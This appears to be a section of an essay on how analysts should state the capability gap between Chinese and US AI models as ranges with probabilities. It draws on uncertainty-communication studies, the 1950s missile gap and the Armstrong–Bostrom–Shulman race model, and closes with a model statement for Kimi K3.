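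CAISI's later assessment found that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, but gave no percentage. ICD 203 defines "probable", like "likely", as 55% to 80%, but it is an intelligence community standard and CAISI belongs to a standards agency, so readers can't assume CAISI uses that scale. A reader might reasonably take its "probably" to mean anything from 55% to 95%. CAISI explains its methods and lists its results at length, which gives readers some basis for judging confidence. It could state how likely its main findings are to be wrong in another sentence or two.

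### Whether readers can use a range

The economist Charles Manski (2020) criticises unjustified precision in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that the US health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office published no range, although the effects of such a large reform were very hard to predict. Manski argues more generally that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less believable.

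For example, one ECI method gives a single figure of 5.3 months for Kimi K3's lag, but all the defensible methods together give only a range of 4.4 to 6.1 months. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two sides publish precise but contradictory figures. The two-month lag implied by DeepSeek's own results and CAISI's figure of eight months are close to an example of this.

The usual objection to reporting ranges is that decision-makers ignore them. Manski himself repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Experiments support part of this worry. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. Participants paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals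 when they learned the results of studies.

Readers can also misread a range by treating the values that suit their existing views as the more likely ones, a tendency Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See*. A reader who wants export controls could see "three to eight months" and assume the gap is probably close to three. Stating the most likely value with the range leaves less room for this misreading.

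Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) report more encouraging results in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, based on experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received them in words. But making their own estimates in numbers worsened participants' overconfidence, which is a warning for analysts.

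Analysts may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal statements of uncertainty did. The participants were members of the public, so officials might react differently, but the result gives no reason to prefer "about eight months" to a range.

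Defining probability words does not ensure that readers understand them as intended. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that readers in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended, and that they came nearer to the intended meaning when percentages appeared beside the words in the text. Together, these studies favour giving a central estimate, a range with its probability, and a percentage next to any word such as "likely". Since some officials will still overlook the range, the analyst should also state the tail probability that matters for their decision. A statement such as "There is a one-in-five chance that you have less than three months" is harder to ignore than an interval.

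### The missile gap

False certainty about a rival has misled governments before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

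In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational missiles, while the United States had dozens.

The forecast was based on little evidence. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production. Analysts therefore relied heavily on what Soviet industry could build if the government chose to. The agencies also had their own interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. The forecasts fell sharply once satellites began to photograph much more of the country in August 1960.

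An analyst who converts Chinese chip counts or investment directly into future models would make a similar mistake, since a country may not use its resources in the way a rival expects. The comparison is weaker for released Chinese models because anyone can test them, while hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union could inspect its missiles. It is most relevant to unreleased models and to forecasts several years ahead. A report should also state what a developer could do separately from what it will probably do, because public debate in the 1950s often confused the two.

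### Whether publishing a gap can speed up a race

An estimate can also change the situation it describes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of a disaster is 1 − s.

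The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is represented in the model by enmity, e. This ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that the leader's capability is Δ higher. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up if losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can safely choose

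s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A narrow lead that both sides know about is therefore very dangerous in this model.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. Solving the game for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 gives a more mixed picture:

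| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster, e = 1 | Average chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor the rival's | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The increase comes from each team learning its own capability. Real developers already know much of that, so publishing an estimate of the gap mainly moves them from the second row to the third. On average, this doesn't change the danger at full enmity and reduces it at half enmity. The effect varies greatly around these averages, because publishing a narrow gap increases the danger and publishing a wide one reduces it.

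A wrong estimate can also do harm. A leader may underestimate its lead, as American officials did when they overrated the Soviet Union. If the true lead is 0.5 but the leader believes it is 0.2, then with full enmity it chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the leader instead believes a lead of 0.2 is 0.5, it chooses a safety level too high to keep it ahead, and a better-informed follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3.

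The model assumes one race with one prize, and it leaves out governments, which could regulate the teams or negotiate between them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more recent model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the capability gap is one of four parameters. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints in response. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more worried about catastrophe, but not if it gets fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger may slow a race more than any estimate of who is ahead.

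Evidence from politics also suggests that talk of a race affects policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how US technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation and for military contracts. The policy researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. This does not show that published estimates caused any particular decision, and companies made such claims long before good estimates existed. If careful estimates were withheld, the debate would probably rely on numbers from people with something to sell. But a headline that reports only the smallest plausible gap could have the harmful effect described in the Armstrong model, so the range belongs in the first sentence of a report.

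### A model statement

The following statement describes Kimi K3 on its release day. The interval is a judgement, and it is wider than the spread between ECI methods to allow for later revisions of the index.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Backward-looking lag in general capability, measured on the ECI, between the best publicly released Chinese model and the best publicly released US models |
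| Date | 16 July 2026, using the September 2026 edition of the index |
| Estimate and range | 5.5 months, with a 90% interval from 3 to 8 months |
| Tail | About a 5% chance that the lag was under 3 months |
| Confidence | Moderate. Several methods agree, but most of them use the same index, and the Artificial Analysis index gives only 1.5 months |
| Known direction of bias | Probably too short as an estimate of what US developers could build, because they had stronger unreleased models. One analyst would add about two months |
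| What would change it | A revision of the ECI that moves Kimi K3 past a neighbouring US model, signs of contamination on either side, or reliable dates for when companies finished training |
| Unsuitable uses | Planning for cyberattacks, where Kimi K3 was further behind, or predicting when Chinese models will match the current US frontier |

Most people will quote only one sentence, so the analyst should write that sentence too: "In July 2026 the best public Chinese model was about five and a half months behind the best US models in general capability, with a 90% chance that the true gap was between three and eight months."
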